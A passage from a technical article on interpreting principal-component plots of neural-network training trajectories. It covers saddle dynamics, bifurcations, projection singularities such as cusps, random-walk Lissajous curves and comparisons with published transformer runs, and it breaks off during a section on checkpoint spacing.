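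The proofs cover far fewer cases than the experiments. Saddle-to-saddle results for transformers have needed assumptions such as diagonal attention matrices and vanishingly small initial weights, as *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* notes. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses a common type of nonlinear network, but only its escape from the first saddle. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics over a whole training run as an open problem for deeper networks.

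### When the landscape itself changes

In models of cell development, outside signals can change the potential landscape while the cell is on it. At a bifurcation, a stable state appears, disappears or becomes unstable. A cell in a state that disappears has to move to another one, which begins a new stage.

Whether a change of stage bends the path depends on the bifurcation. Let z be the state and p a slowly rising control, with p plotted vertically against z. In a fold catastrophe, z′ = p + z². For negative p there is a stable state at z = −√(−p) and an unstable one at z = √(−p), and the two merge and vanish at p = 0. The path follows the parabola p = −z² up to its top, where the tangent is already horizontal, and then moves rapidly in that horizontal direction. The path has no corner because only its speed changes abruptly.

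In a pitchfork bifurcation, z′ = pz − z³. The state z = 0 is stable until p = 0 and unstable afterwards, when new stable states appear at z = ±√p. The path climbs straight up, continues past p = 0 while z is still tiny, and then swings sideways to one of the new states. The path therefore bends tightly, but after the bifurcation.

Biologists usually can't measure the control directly. Hoogland and colleagues cite a 2023 study of gene activity in developing blood cells by Freedman and colleagues, in which the control is a developmental time inferred from the data rather than clock time. They also cite Rand and colleagues (2021) and Sáez and colleagues (2022) for biologists' focus on the geometry of the boundaries.

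When the loss is fixed, the surface stays the same as the weights move across it, so no minimum can disappear. A bend at a saddle comes from the path's position on the surface. A true bifurcation requires something to vary, such as the mix of training data or the strength of a penalty on large weights. One might also treat slowly changing weights as the control parameter for faster ones. In Chen and colleagues' transformer, for example, the growth rate of attention at the second critical point is proportional to the fourth power of the size of the embeddings. But this approach requires showing that the two sets of weights move at different speeds.

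Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, finds a control that drifts during training. He attaches a clustering model to a network's internal states without letting it influence the network. The cluster centres all start at one point, and this arrangement becomes unstable through a pitchfork bifurcation once the clusters' precision exceeds one over the largest variance of the internal states. In networks learning modular arithmetic, this happened within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before the visible change. Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, shortened the delay. The potential is the clustering model's, so the result doesn't show that the network's own loss bifurcated. If the result carries over to output space, a bend in the trajectory would mark the visible change, which could come thousands of steps after the loss of stability.

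Singular learning theory has a control of its own, the number of training examples n. In Bayesian learning, the preferred region of weights is the one with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss at the best point in the region and λ is its LLC. A region with lower loss but a higher LLC takes over once n/ln n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. If those differences are 2 and 0.01, the switch comes at about 1,460 examples. This explains why simple solutions might give way to complex ones, but it describes a shift of probability between regions and says nothing about the shape of a path. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training remains unclear.

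### Runs without plateaus

The main objection to the saddle account is that many runs show no sign of a saddle. Hoogland and colleagues point out that their language model's test loss has no clear plateaus, although they would expect plateaus if training had passed close to a critical point. They also found no place where the trajectory as a whole stopped, although some of its projections had singular points. They expect larger models to behave the same way.

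Theory suggests that training does not always pass close to a saddle. Jacot and colleagues show that large enough starting weights put a wide linear network close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle. Zhang and colleagues found that plateaus gradually shortened as the starting weights increased, because the path no longer came so close to the saddles. They also expect some networks, such as those with tanh units, to miss the later saddles even when the starting weights are small.

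A model can develop in stages even when its loss curve is smooth, because the loss is an average. If the model learns thousands of things at different times, one may be finishing while many others are under way, so the loss keeps falling. An abrupt drop in the loss also needn't mean that any single component changed abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect was a sharp transition.

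Ongoing learning also weakens the bend. Suppose the outputs move at speed 1 in one direction before a boundary and at speed 1 in a perpendicular direction after it, while everything else the model is learning adds a steady drift D at right angles to both. The angle of the turn is then

arccos(D²/(1 + D²)).

The trajectory turns by 90° with no drift (D = 0), 60° when D = 1 and only 26° when D = 3. Its speed is √(1 + D²) both before and after the turn, so it need not slow almost to a stop, as it would near a saddle.

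A bend might also mark a shift from chaotic to stable learning, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*. They trained two image classifiers and found a change of direction early in each run, at about 2,500 steps in one of them. Before that point, a tiny change to the weights led to a quite different solution, and afterwards it made little difference. However, they measured the angle between weight vectors from the origin, which can change even when the weights move in a straight line.

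Hoogland and colleagues propose that a stage can end without a critical point when the model has gained all it can from a quick approximate solution for some inputs but keeps improving on the rest. That steady improvement would act like the drift D. A plot of the plane perpendicular to the drift would still show the full right angle.

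## What projection to a plane adds and removes

A PC plot keeps two coordinates of each checkpoint and discards the rest, so it doesn't show motion along the discarded directions. The plotted point can therefore stop or turn sharply while the outputs keep changing steadily, or continue straight while the outputs change direction. Exact cusps are rare in projections of a smooth curve, but near-cusps, crossings and turning points are common.

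### What almost every projection looks like

Take a smooth closed curve in three or more dimensions that never stops and never meets itself. Almost every projection of it to a plane has three properties:

- The velocity is never zero, so there are no cusps.
- At most two points of the curve land on the same spot.
- Where two points do land on the same spot, the two parts of the curve cross at an angle.

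"Almost every" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so a plane picked at random has probability zero of being one. Knot theorists rely on this when they draw knots on paper. They call a projection regular if it has only finitely many crossings of this kind and no triple point, tangency or cusp (*Ropelength-Filtered Reidemeister Graphs*, 2026). The viewing directions that don't give a regular projection have measure zero on the sphere of all directions (*Two complete invariants of oriented knots*, 2023).

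The theorem rests on results by Hassler Whitney and John Mather. Whitney worked out what a typical smooth map from a curve to a plane looks like. Golubitsky and Guillemin (1973) give the modern version in *Stable Mappings and Their Singularities*: a map from a closed curve to the plane is stable exactly when it has the properties above. A map is stable if every nearby map is the same up to smooth changes of coordinates (*Singularities of families of mappings*). Whitney's result allows any change to the map, but someone drawing a PC plot can only choose a different plane. Mather proved in 1973 that changing the plane is enough. *Generic Projections in the Semi-nice Dimensions*, by du Plessis and Wall, states his theorem as saying that almost every linear projection is stable for a range of dimensions that includes curves projected to a plane.

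We can see why cusps are missing by counting equations. If u₁ and u₂ are the axes of the plot and a(t) is the trajectory, the plotted point stops only when

u₁ᵀa′(t) = 0 and u₂ᵀa′(t) = 0.

These are two equations in one unknown, t. Each score may well have turning points, but usually no turning point of one score coincides with a turning point of the other. For both equations to hold, the whole velocity would have to lie in the discarded directions. Queffelec (2024), in *Reidemeister's theorem using transversality*, counts equations and unknowns in this way for cusps and for the ways parts of a curve can meet. The definitions of an inflection (κ = 0) and a vertex (κ′ = 0) extend the count to the other features.

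| Feature of the plot | Equations | Times to choose | Survives a small change of plane? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning point of one score | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Inflection | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Vertex | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Two parts cross at an angle | 2 | 2 | yes |
| Cusp | 2 | 1 | no |
| Two parts touch along a shared tangent | 3 | 2 | no |
| Three parts meet at a point | 4 | 3 | no |

A training run has two ends, but that makes no difference to the count.

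Crossings are purely a product of projection. For a curve in three dimensions to meet itself, all three coordinates must agree at two different times, which gives three equations in two unknowns, and these usually have no solution. In a plane only two coordinates have to agree. The two checkpoints at a crossing in a PC plot share two scores but may differ in everything else, so the crossing doesn't show that the network returned to an earlier behaviour.

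The theorem has limits as a guide to PC plots. It assumes that the trajectory never stops; if it does, the plotted point stops in every plane. The theorem also concerns planes chosen without regard to the curve, whereas PCA computes its plane from the curve. Finally, it excludes only exact cusps. *Looking at bent wires* (1995) notes that when someone looks at a knot with one eye, a slight movement of the eye breaks up every singularity except a crossing. A cusp broken up in this way can leave a feature that still looks very much like a cusp.

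### The twisted cubic seen almost end-on

The twisted cubic is the curve (t, t², t³). Its velocity is (1, 2t, 3t²), so its speed is never below 1. At t = 0 it bends gently, with a radius of curvature of 0.5.

Viewed along the first axis, it becomes (t², t³), the ordinary cusp. The curve is heading straight along the line of sight at t = 0, so the plotted point stops even though the point in space doesn't. If we tilt the line of sight slightly, to the direction (1, 0, ε), the plot becomes

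(t², t³ − εt).

(A true perpendicular projection also shrinks the vertical coordinate by a factor of √(1 + ε²), which is 0.5% at ε = 0.1.)

| ε | Shape of the plot | Vertical coordinate | Speed in the plot at t = 0 | Radius at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | small loop | turns at t = −0.18 and t = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 0 | ordinary cusp | levels off at t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | rounded turn | rises throughout | 0.1 | 0.005 |

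The horizontal coordinate reverses direction at t = 0 in all three cases. The plot's radius of curvature there is ε²/2, as with the earlier curve (t², t³ + εt). A tilt of 0.1, or about 6°, makes the bend in the plot a hundred times tighter than the one in space. For ε = −0.1, the direction of motion turns by 86° in the plot between t = −0.05 and t = 0.05, compared with 11° in space.

For ε = 0.1, the loop closes at the point (0.1, 0), which the curve reaches at t = −0.32 and again at t = 0.32. The loop is only 0.024 high, so in a plot a few units wide, the loop, the cusp and the rounded turn are hard to tell apart by eye. They are easier to tell apart in graphs of the two scores against time, because the vertical coordinate reverses direction twice in the loop and never in the other two.

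These shapes are typical of near-cusps. Eggers and Suramlishvili (2017), in *Singularity theory of plane curves and its applications*, explain that a single parameter is enough to describe every slight deformation of an ordinary cusp, up to smooth changes of coordinates. Their example is a point attached to a rolling wheel. A point on the rim traces a path with a cusp each time it touches the ground. A point slightly inside the rim traces rounded turns instead, and a point slightly outside it traces loops.

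Exact cusps are rare even for this simple curve. Moe (2008), in *Rational Cuspidal Curves*, finds that a projection of the twisted cubic has at most one cusp, and only if the centre of projection lies on one of the curve's tangent lines. The parallel projections used here produce a cusp only if the line of sight matches the direction of the velocity (1, 2t, 3t²) at some t, and those directions form a single curve on the sphere of possible views.

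Near-cusps are much more common. Suppose that the direction of motion of a curve in three dimensions turns through K radians in total over a run. The views within a small angle δ of the direction of motion at some time form a band around a curve of length K on the sphere, plus an identical band on the opposite side. Together they cover about

4δK / 4π = δK/π

of the sphere, as long as the bands don't overlap. If the direction turns through 180° in total, then K = π and the share is simply δ. So about 10% of views come within 0.1 radians, or 6°, of the line of motion at some point in the run. At the moment of closest alignment, the plot shrinks the radius of the bend by a factor of sin²δ, which makes the bend at least a hundred times tighter than it is in space. Someone who looks at several plots of several runs should expect to find a few sharp points of this kind.

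### A stop, or motion out of the plane

A sharp point in an otherwise smooth PC plot therefore means that the trajectory either nearly stopped or kept moving mainly out of the plane.

The plot alone doesn't show which of these happened. Compare the curves

(t², t³ + 0.1t, 0) and (t², t³ + 0.1t, t).

The two curves have identical plots in the first two coordinates at every instant, so no measurement of shape, speed or curvature in the plot can distinguish them. But at t = 0, the speed in the full space has dropped to 0.1 along the first curve and is about 1 along the second.

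The two causes suggest different accounts of training. We would expect a near-stop if the weights passed close to a saddle. Motion out of the plane means the outputs were still changing, perhaps as fast as at any other time in the run, but in directions the two plotted components don't capture. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the plot, such as the distance between successive checkpoints in the full output space.

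A plot can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the motion, because variance measures how far the checkpoints spread, not how fast they move. Suppose one score is sin t and another is 0.2 sin 10t. Over a full cycle, a plot that omitted the second score would lose only 4% of their combined variance but 80% of their mean squared speed.

The regression model in the 2024 preprint is probably a real example. Hoogland and colleagues report a cusp in the plot of PC1 against PC2 near one of their stage boundaries, but smooth vertices in the two plots that include PC3. According to their check of the individual scores, PC1 and PC2 each had a critical point near step 34,500, but PC3 did not. If so, the trajectory was moving along PC3, at right angles to the plot with the cusp. This agrees with their observation that some projections were singular although the trajectory itself was not.

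The cusp may still be meaningful, because two scores rarely turn at the same moment in a plane chosen at random. When they turn at nearly the same time, possible causes include a change in what the network was learning and the way PCA chooses its axes.

Projection can also hide a real turn. Suppose the outputs move in direction p before a stage boundary and at the same speed in a perpendicular direction q after it. What the plot shows depends on the direction it discards:

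- If it discards p − q, both parts of the path lie along p + q, and the plotted point passes straight through the boundary without changing speed.
- If it discards p + q, the plotted point reverses, so the right angle becomes a turn of 180°.
- If it discards q, the plotted point stops at the boundary and stays there for the whole of the next stage.

Intermediate views give every angle between 0° and 180°, so the sharpness of a turn in one plot is a poor guide to how much the direction of learning changed. A smooth stretch doesn't rule out a stage boundary.

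### Turning points are stable but cheap

Unlike a cusp, a turning point survives small changes. Eggers and Suramlishvili give the example of t², which has a minimum at t = 0. Adding a slight slope gives t² + εt, and the minimum moves to t = −ε/2. For functions of one variable, Golubitsky and Guillemin's condition for stability amounts to having only ordinary turning points like this one, each at a different height. A little noise in the outputs or a small rotation of the axes will therefore move a clear turning point in a score without removing it.

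How far it moves depends on how sharply the score turns. Rotating the axis by a small angle α towards the direction of motion shifts the turning point by roughly

α × (speed of the trajectory) / (acceleration along the axis).

At t = 0, the twisted cubic has speed 1 and its second coordinate has acceleration 2, so a rotation of 0.1 radians shifts that coordinate's turning point by 0.05. A broad, shallow turn has a smaller acceleration and shifts further, so its date is less reliable than its existence.

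But stability isn't evidence of a stage boundary, since a suitable axis can put a turning point almost anywhere. For any time t₀, if an axis u is perpendicular to the velocity at t₀, the coordinate uᵀa(t) has zero derivative there. In a space of N dimensions, these axes fill a subspace of N − 1 dimensions. If the trajectory is curving at t₀, some of them give an ordinary maximum or minimum.

The twisted cubic shows how easy this is. For any number s, the coordinate along (−2s, 1, 0) is

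t² − 2st = (t − s)² − s²,

which has its minimum at t = s. (Scaling the axis to unit length doesn't change the time of the minimum.) Nothing special happens to the curve at s. We could place the turning point at t = 0.3, at t = 0.31 or at any other time simply by choosing the axis to suit.

The meaning of a turning point therefore depends on how the axis was chosen. If a researcher decides in advance to follow the network's score for one token, a maximum shows that the score rose and then fell. A principal component is a weighted sum of many outputs, so its score can turn without any of them reversing. In the three-input example at the start, the second component's score turned when the network moved on to the third input, although no output ever went down. That turning point did mark a change of stage, but only because the component gave opposite signs to things that the network learned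 at different times.

### Cusps in a family of runs

Suppose someone repeats the training, changing one setting s each time, such as the learning rate or the diversity of the training tasks, and plots all the runs on the same axes. A cusp still needs two equations, but now there are two unknowns, t and s. Cusps can therefore occur at isolated values of s, and a small change of plane moves them without removing them.

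If ε in the twisted cubic example is the training setting, runs with ε > 0 have a loop, runs with ε < 0 have a rounded turn, and the run with ε = 0 has a cusp. Tilting the plane slightly moves the cusp to a run with a slightly different ε. Queffelec uses the same family to describe the shadow of a knot as someone moves the rope. The shadow has a cusp only at isolated instants, when a small curl appears or disappears, a change knot theorists call the first Reidemeister move.

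A cusp in a single run is weak evidence about whether the cusp is stable in this sense. But if runs at nearby settings change from a loop to a rounded turn, it is reasonable to infer a true cusp in between. Even a true cusp would not show that training stopped, because the speed of the twisted cubic never falls below 1 for any ε.

Whitney found another kind of stable cusp by treating the whole family as one map. Each pair (s, t) is a point on a surface, and the projection sends it to a point in the plane. In a typical map from a surface to a plane, as Golubitsky and Guillemin explain, the only singularities are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which occur at isolated points. Suitable coordinates put them in these forms:

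- fold: (s, t) → (s, t²)
- cusp: (s, t) → (s, t³ + st)

At a fold, the surface doubles back over itself in the plane, like a sheet of cloth. A fold is the two-dimensional counterpart of a turning point.

How the second coordinate, t³ + st, changes over time depends on the sign of s. When s is positive, the coordinate rises throughout. When s = 0, it levels off for an instant. When s is negative, it rises, temporarily reverses, then rises again, with turning points at t = ±√(−s/3). In the plane, these turning points trace the curve (−3t², −2t³), which has an ordinary cusp at the origin. The same curve bounds the region with three stationary points in the cusp catastrophe.

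In these coordinates, each run moves along a straight vertical line and has no visible cusp. The cusp is in the outline formed by many runs, so finding it requires enough runs to trace that outline. It marks the setting at which a reversal first appears.

The outline of a surface can have stable cusps, although a projected curve can't. Hass (2022), in *Surfaces and Their Profile Curves*, describes the geometry for a surface in ordinary space. The points where our line of sight grazes the surface form a curve, and the outline is the projection of that curve. The outline has a cusp where the curve points directly along the line of sight. Hass's model for the curve is (t², t³, t), which is the twisted cubic with its coordinates in a different order. If we move our eye, the grazing points form a different curve, but it also has a point where it runs along the line of sight, so the outline keeps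 a cusp. *CAT(0) geometry of complex curve complements and families* (2024) describes the same contrast for complex surfaces, where a generic projection of a curve has only crossings but the outlines of almost all surfaces have cusps.

All of this requires the outputs to vary smoothly with s. Changing the random seed from run to run would break that condition, because no smooth path connects one seed to the next. Even with a fixed seed, the condition may fail early in training, when tiny changes to the weights led Zhou and colleagues' image classifiers to reach different solutions. Neighbouring settings could then give unrelated curves, and Whitney's theorem wouldn't apply.

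## Turning points that PCA produces by itself

When PCA is applied to a single training run, at most one PC score can rise or fall throughout. Every other score must have a turning point, whether or not the network went through stages. A turning point in PC2 is therefore not by itself evidence of a stage boundary. Its timing might be evidence, but even a random walk has turning points at predictable times, so we need to know those times before interpreting a real run.

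### Why all but one of the scores must turn

Two properties of PC scores together force the turning points. Each score sums to zero over the checkpoints because the data are centred, and any two scores are uncorrelated because the components are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

Let y and z be two scores recorded at T checkpoints. Multiplying out the brackets gives

Σₛ Σₜ (yₛ − yₜ)(zₛ − zₜ) = 2T Σₜ yₜzₜ − 2(Σₜ yₜ)(Σₜ zₜ).

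Both terms on the right are zero for PC scores. Suppose neither score ever falls and neither is constant. Then no product on the left is negative, and the product for the first and last checkpoints is positive, so the left side can't be zero. This is Chebyshev's sum inequality: two non-constant increasing sequences always have positive covariance. If one of the scores falls throughout, we can flip its sign and use the same argument.

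If PC1 rises throughout, PC2 must also change sign at least twice. Suppose it changed sign only once, and let c be a value of PC1 between the checkpoints on either side of the change. Then (PC1 − c) × PC2 would have the same sign at every checkpoint where it wasn't zero, but its sum over the checkpoints must be zero. PC2 therefore starts on one side of zero, crosses to the other and comes back.

These turning points do not depend on how neural networks learn. Suppose a model has two outputs, t and t², recorded at t = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both outputs rise smoothly and follow the same formulas throughout.

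| t | Outputs | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −6.30 | −0.60 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −5.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | (2, 4) | −1.95 | 0.45 |
| 3 | (3, 9) | 3.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | (4, 16) | 10.19 | −0.30 |

PC1 explains 99.6% of the variance and rises throughout, so PC2 has to turn, which it does at t = 2. If we keep recording until t = 8, the turning point moves to t = 4. The model did the same thing at t = 2 in both recordings, so the turning point depends on when the recording ended.

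The turning point in the three-input example at the start was also forced, because PC1 rose throughout. But PC2 could turn only at the corner, where the stage changed, because a score can't turn in the middle of a straight line.

The turning point stays at the corner even if the stage boundary is far from the middle of the run. Suppose the network learns the first two inputs in two checkpoint intervals and the third in the next six. PC2 then falls from 0.57 to −0.91 at the third of the nine checkpoints, which is the stage boundary and a quarter of the way through the run, and rises to 0.79 by the end.

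### The curve of a random walk

A random walk, in which each step goes in a random direction, is a more demanding comparison. In a space with far more dimensions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular, so all such walks have nearly the same PC scores.

If each step has length 1, the inner product of the positions at times s and t is min(s, t), the number of steps they have in common. These inner products determine the similarity matrix G, and G determines the scores. Treating time as continuous from 0 to T, and ignoring a constant factor, a score y has to satisfy

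∫₀ᵀ min(s, t) y(t) dt − constant = λy(s),

where the constant comes from centring. We can solve this in three steps:

1. Differentiating once gives ∫ₛᵀ y(t) dt = λy′(s).
2. The integral is zero at s = T, and also at s = 0 because the score averages zero. The score is therefore level at both ends of the run.
3. Differentiating again gives −y = λy″, whose solutions with level ends are yₖ(t) = cos(kπt/T), with λₖ = T²/(π²k²).

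The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so component k explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for PC1, 15% for PC2 and 7% for PC3. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) derived the same scores and shares for walks in discrete steps.

PC1 is half a cosine wave and PC2 is a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola with its vertex at half time. PC3 turns one third and two thirds of the way through the run, and plotting it against PC1 gives an S-shaped curve. These plots are Lissajous curves, which are made by plotting one sinusoid against another. Someone who didn't know the parabola's origin could easily describe it as two stages separated by a turn. No two of the first three scores have zero slope at the same time except at the ends of the run, so the plots have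 no cusps in between.

The derivation assumed only that the steps are perpendicular and equally long, not that they are random. A network that learned a hundred unrelated skills one after another, each moving its outputs the same distance in a new direction, would have almost the same PC scores as a random walk. It would have 99 real stage boundaries, and PC2 would turn near the fiftieth, which would be no more important than the rest. A PC plot that looks like a random walk therefore doesn't show that training had no stages.

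Steps that shrink over time move the turning points earlier. If the step size falls tenfold exponentially over the run, PC2 turns about 26% of the way through. If it falls a hundredfold, PC2 turns at about 16%, and PC3 at about 9% and 25%. The first three components' shares of variance hardly change, at 65%, 14% and 6%.

The order of the turning points is more robust. The equation for the scores belongs to a class that the mathematician Charles Sturm studied in the 1830s, and his results imply that the following holds however the step size or the checkpoint spacing varies:

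- PC1 never turns.
- PC2 turns once.
- PC3 turns twice, once before PC2 does and once after.

A steady drift in one direction increases PC1's share of the variance but leaves the turning points almost where they were. With a strong drift, PC1 rises throughout, PC2 is the full cosine wave and still turns at half time, and PC3 turns at about 33% and 67%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein say that PC1 then picks out the drift and the other components behave like those of a walk without drift. This can't be exactly right, because the leading score of a driftless walk never turns, and PC2 can't have that shape when PC1 already rises throughout.

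### Tests on simulated walks and trained networks

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas on a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The scores differed from the predicted cosines by less than the width of the plotted lines. In only 1,000 dimensions, with steps that favoured some directions over others, the curves were noisier but kept their shapes. Adding momentum, so that each step partly repeats the last, doesn't change each component's share of the variance in the limit of a long walk.

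They also studied a walk with a pull towards the origin, which is closer to training near a minimum of the loss:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ,

where ξₜ is the random step and α is the strength of the pull. Starting from the origin, this process looks like an ordinary random walk for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. It then wanders at a nearly constant distance from the origin. In runs of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to those of a free walk at α = 0.0001 and unrecognisable at α = 0.1.

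For real training, they used a linear image classifier and ResNet-50-v2, an image-recognition network with about 25 million weights. They trained ResNet for 150,000 steps and recorded its weights every 100 steps, and at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end. In the middle of training, its PC plots strongly resembled those of a random walk. Each component's share of the variance also matched, except PC1's, which was too large, as we would expect from a walk with drift. The resemblance weakened late in training. Over the whole run, the plots looked more like those of a walk with shrinking steps.

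This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce Lissajous-like curves. But the evidence concerns weights, and steps that are roughly perpendicular in weight space may not be in output space.

Smoothness can also produce wave-like components, even without random steps, as Shinn shows in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that PCA finds oscillating components when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when they are shifted copies of each other. They point out that very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components, which makes it hard to tell where a component came from.

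An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through the case of shifted copies. Suppose neuron i has the response aᵢz(t + τᵢ), where z is a bump shared by all the neurons, aᵢ is a scale and τᵢ is a small shift. Then

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The leading component resembles z, and the next one resembles its derivative, even though there is only one underlying signal.

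Suppose every output follows the same S-shaped learning curve during training, with slightly different delays. PC1 would look like the S-curve, and PC2 would look like its slope, which is greatest halfway up. If the change came near the middle of the run, PC2 would turn around when the network was learning fastest. The turning point would come from a real event but mark the middle of a stage instead of a boundary.

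### Horseshoes, genetic maps and cosine content

Researchers in other fields knew of these curves long before anyone applied PCA to training. Statisticians call the parabola a horseshoe. It often appears in multidimensional scaling, which maps a set of items using the distances between them. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses one from the 2005 votes of the US House of Representatives and shows that horseshoes arise when the items have a hidden order but the distances carry information only about near neighbours. For checkpoints, the order is time. In a high-dimensional random walk, successive steps are perpendicular, so the distance between two checkpoints grows only as the square root of the time between them. This compresses long gaps, which bends the line into a horseshoe.

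In 2008 the geneticists John Novembre and Matthew Stephens raised the same problem for maps of human genetic variation. They showed that PCA produces gradients and waves in such maps whenever genetic similarity declines with distance. Earlier researchers had interpreted these patterns as traces of ancient migrations, but the patterns alone don't show that a particular migration took place.

In molecular dynamics, Berk Hess compared the principal components of protein motion with those of random diffusion in 2000. He went on to define the cosine content of a score,

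(2/T) (∫₀ᵀ cos(kπt/T) yₖ(t) dt)² / ∫₀ᵀ yₖ(t)² dt,

which is 1 if the score is exactly the cosine expected from a random walk and 0 if it is uncorrelated with that cosine. A value near 1 warns that the simulation may have been too short for the protein to do more than drift.

A high cosine content can't rule out a stage boundary, especially for PC1. A score that rises in a straight line has a cosine content of 0.99. A score that is flat except for one abrupt jump has a cosine content of 0.81 if the jump comes halfway through, and 0.54 if it comes a quarter of the way through. The measure is therefore better at identifying scores that don't look like a random walk than at showing that no stage boundary occurred.

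### The 2024 transformers against the random walk

Hoogland and colleagues accept that Lissajous curves should be the null hypothesis for their method, and that a turning point alone doesn't establish a developmental event. In an appendix, they plot their models' scores beside those of a simulated random walk of 5,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Many of the models' scores resemble the walk's only during part of training.

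They list the times of the features they found and compare them with critical points of the individual scores. The table gives these times as percentages of the run. For the two models, it includes a time under a score only if that score had a critical point nearby.

| Curve | Variance shares (PC1, PC2, PC3) | PC1 turns at | PC2 turns at | PC3 turns at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk, equal steps | 61%, 15%, 7% | never | 50% | 33%, 67% |
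| Random walk, steps shrinking 100-fold | 65%, 14%, 6% | never | 16% | 9%, 25% |
| Language model | 56%, 15%, 7% | none listed | 14% | 14%, 35% |
| Regression model | 65%, 8%, 5% | 0.5%, 7%, 34% | 0.5%, 7%, 21% | 0.5%, 21%, 34% |

The language model's variance shares are very close to those of a random walk. We can't conclude much from this, since a network learning many unrelated skills in turn would have the same shares. But a large share for PC1 is not evidence of simple, organised development, because a random walk would give PC1 a slightly larger share than the language model does.

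The regression model's shares fit less well, and neither a plain random walk nor one with steady drift reproduces them. PC2 explains only 8% of the variance, about half of what a plain walk predicts. A steady drift could reduce PC2's share to 8%, but it would also raise PC1's to about 79%, and Hoogland and colleagues found 65%.

Neither model has a feature near the halfway point, where PC2 would turn in a walk with equal steps. Two features, at 35% and 34%, are close to one third, and PC3 has a critical point near both. But neither model has a feature near two thirds, where PC3 should turn again, so the agreement at one third is probably a coincidence.

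The early turning times are weaker evidence against the null than they seem. Networks usually change fastest at the start of training, and the PC2 of a walk with shrinking steps also turns early, at about 16%, close to the language model's 14%. Uneven checkpoint spacing can shift these times too.

The order of the turning points is a better test, because neither step size nor spacing affects it. In the regression model, PC1 has critical points near three of the four features. PC1 and PC2 also turn at nearly the same time, 7% of the way through, where Hoogland and colleagues report a cusp. In a random walk with perpendicular steps, PC1 would have no critical points, so the regression model's curve is not just the random walk's curve with its timing changed.

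The language model is a less clear case. The number of listed turning points matches a random walk, with one for PC2 and two for PC3. But PC2 and PC3 both turn near 14%, whereas in a random walk PC3 would turn clearly before PC2 and again after it. How much this counts against the null depends on how close together the two turning points are, and Hoogland and colleagues say only that the critical points were near the features.

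Even a clear mismatch with a random walk's variance shares wouldn't establish a stage boundary. The outputs t and t² have no stages, yet their shares are 99.6% and 0.4%, far from a random walk's. A mismatch shows that the steps weren't all perpendicular, perhaps because the outputs kept moving in the same direction or partly reversed. A change of stage could cause this, but so could a change in the learning rate.

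### Can a forced turning point still locate a stage?

Hoogland and colleagues also warn against dismissing a plot just because it looks like a Lissajous curve. A few stages in which the outputs moved a long way might dominate the plot and produce wave-like scores. The two-stage example above supports this, since PC2 had to turn somewhere and turned exactly at the boundary.

A researcher who has co-written work of this kind extended this idea in an online forum discussion. They suggested that when training has stages, PC1 tends to become a developmental clock, which measures progress through development instead of the number of training steps. The turning point of PC2 would then fall near the midpoint of development, even if that was far from the middle of the run. Later components would divide the clock more finely, like the branches of a binary tree, and so help to locate further stages.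 The researcher had only part of a proof and advised readers to treat the idea with caution.

The conjecture fits the walk with shrinking steps, where PC2 turns early because most of the movement happens early. But that walk has no stages, so such a clock can exist without them. The midpoint of a clock also needn't be a stage boundary. If development consisted of three equally long stages, the midpoint would fall in the middle of the second.

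The best evidence that such turning points can be informative comes from Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers on linear regression problems and varied the number of distinct problems in the training data. With an intermediate number of problems, the models first approached a general method that also works on new problems, then specialised in the ones they had been trained on, so their error on new problems fell and then rose.

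Carroll and colleagues applied PCA to all the runs together, so every run had the same axes. PC1 closely followed the error on a problem that all the models had seen, which fits the idea of a clock. PC2 turned at about the time when the error on new problems was lowest, which was step 2,570 of 150,000 for the model trained on 16 problems, step 9,200 for 64 problems and step 14,700 for 128. All the runs used the same checkpoints, so checkpoint spacing can't explain why PC2 turned later in some runs than in others.

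Analysing the runs together also removes the constraint that forces a single run to turn. The scores have to be uncorrelated over all the runs combined, but within any one run PC1 and PC2 can both rise throughout. In these experiments, models trained on very few problems went straight to the specialised solution, models trained on very many went straight to the general one, and only those in between made the detour. Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in such plots need not be meaningful, and say they trusted this one only because it agreed with the separate measurement of error on new problems.

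## Corners made or removed by checkpoint spacing and smoothing

Checkpoints are separate points, so researchers have to estimate the curve between them, along with its velocity and curvature. The spacing of the checkpoints and the smoothing that joins them can each create or remove a sharp turn.

### Estimating velocity and curvature

Suppose the checkpoints are h training steps apart and y is a PC score. The simplest estimates of its first two derivatives at time t are

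y′ ≈ (y(t + h) − y(t − h)) / 2h

y″ ≈ (y(t + h) − 2y(t) + y(t − h)) / h².

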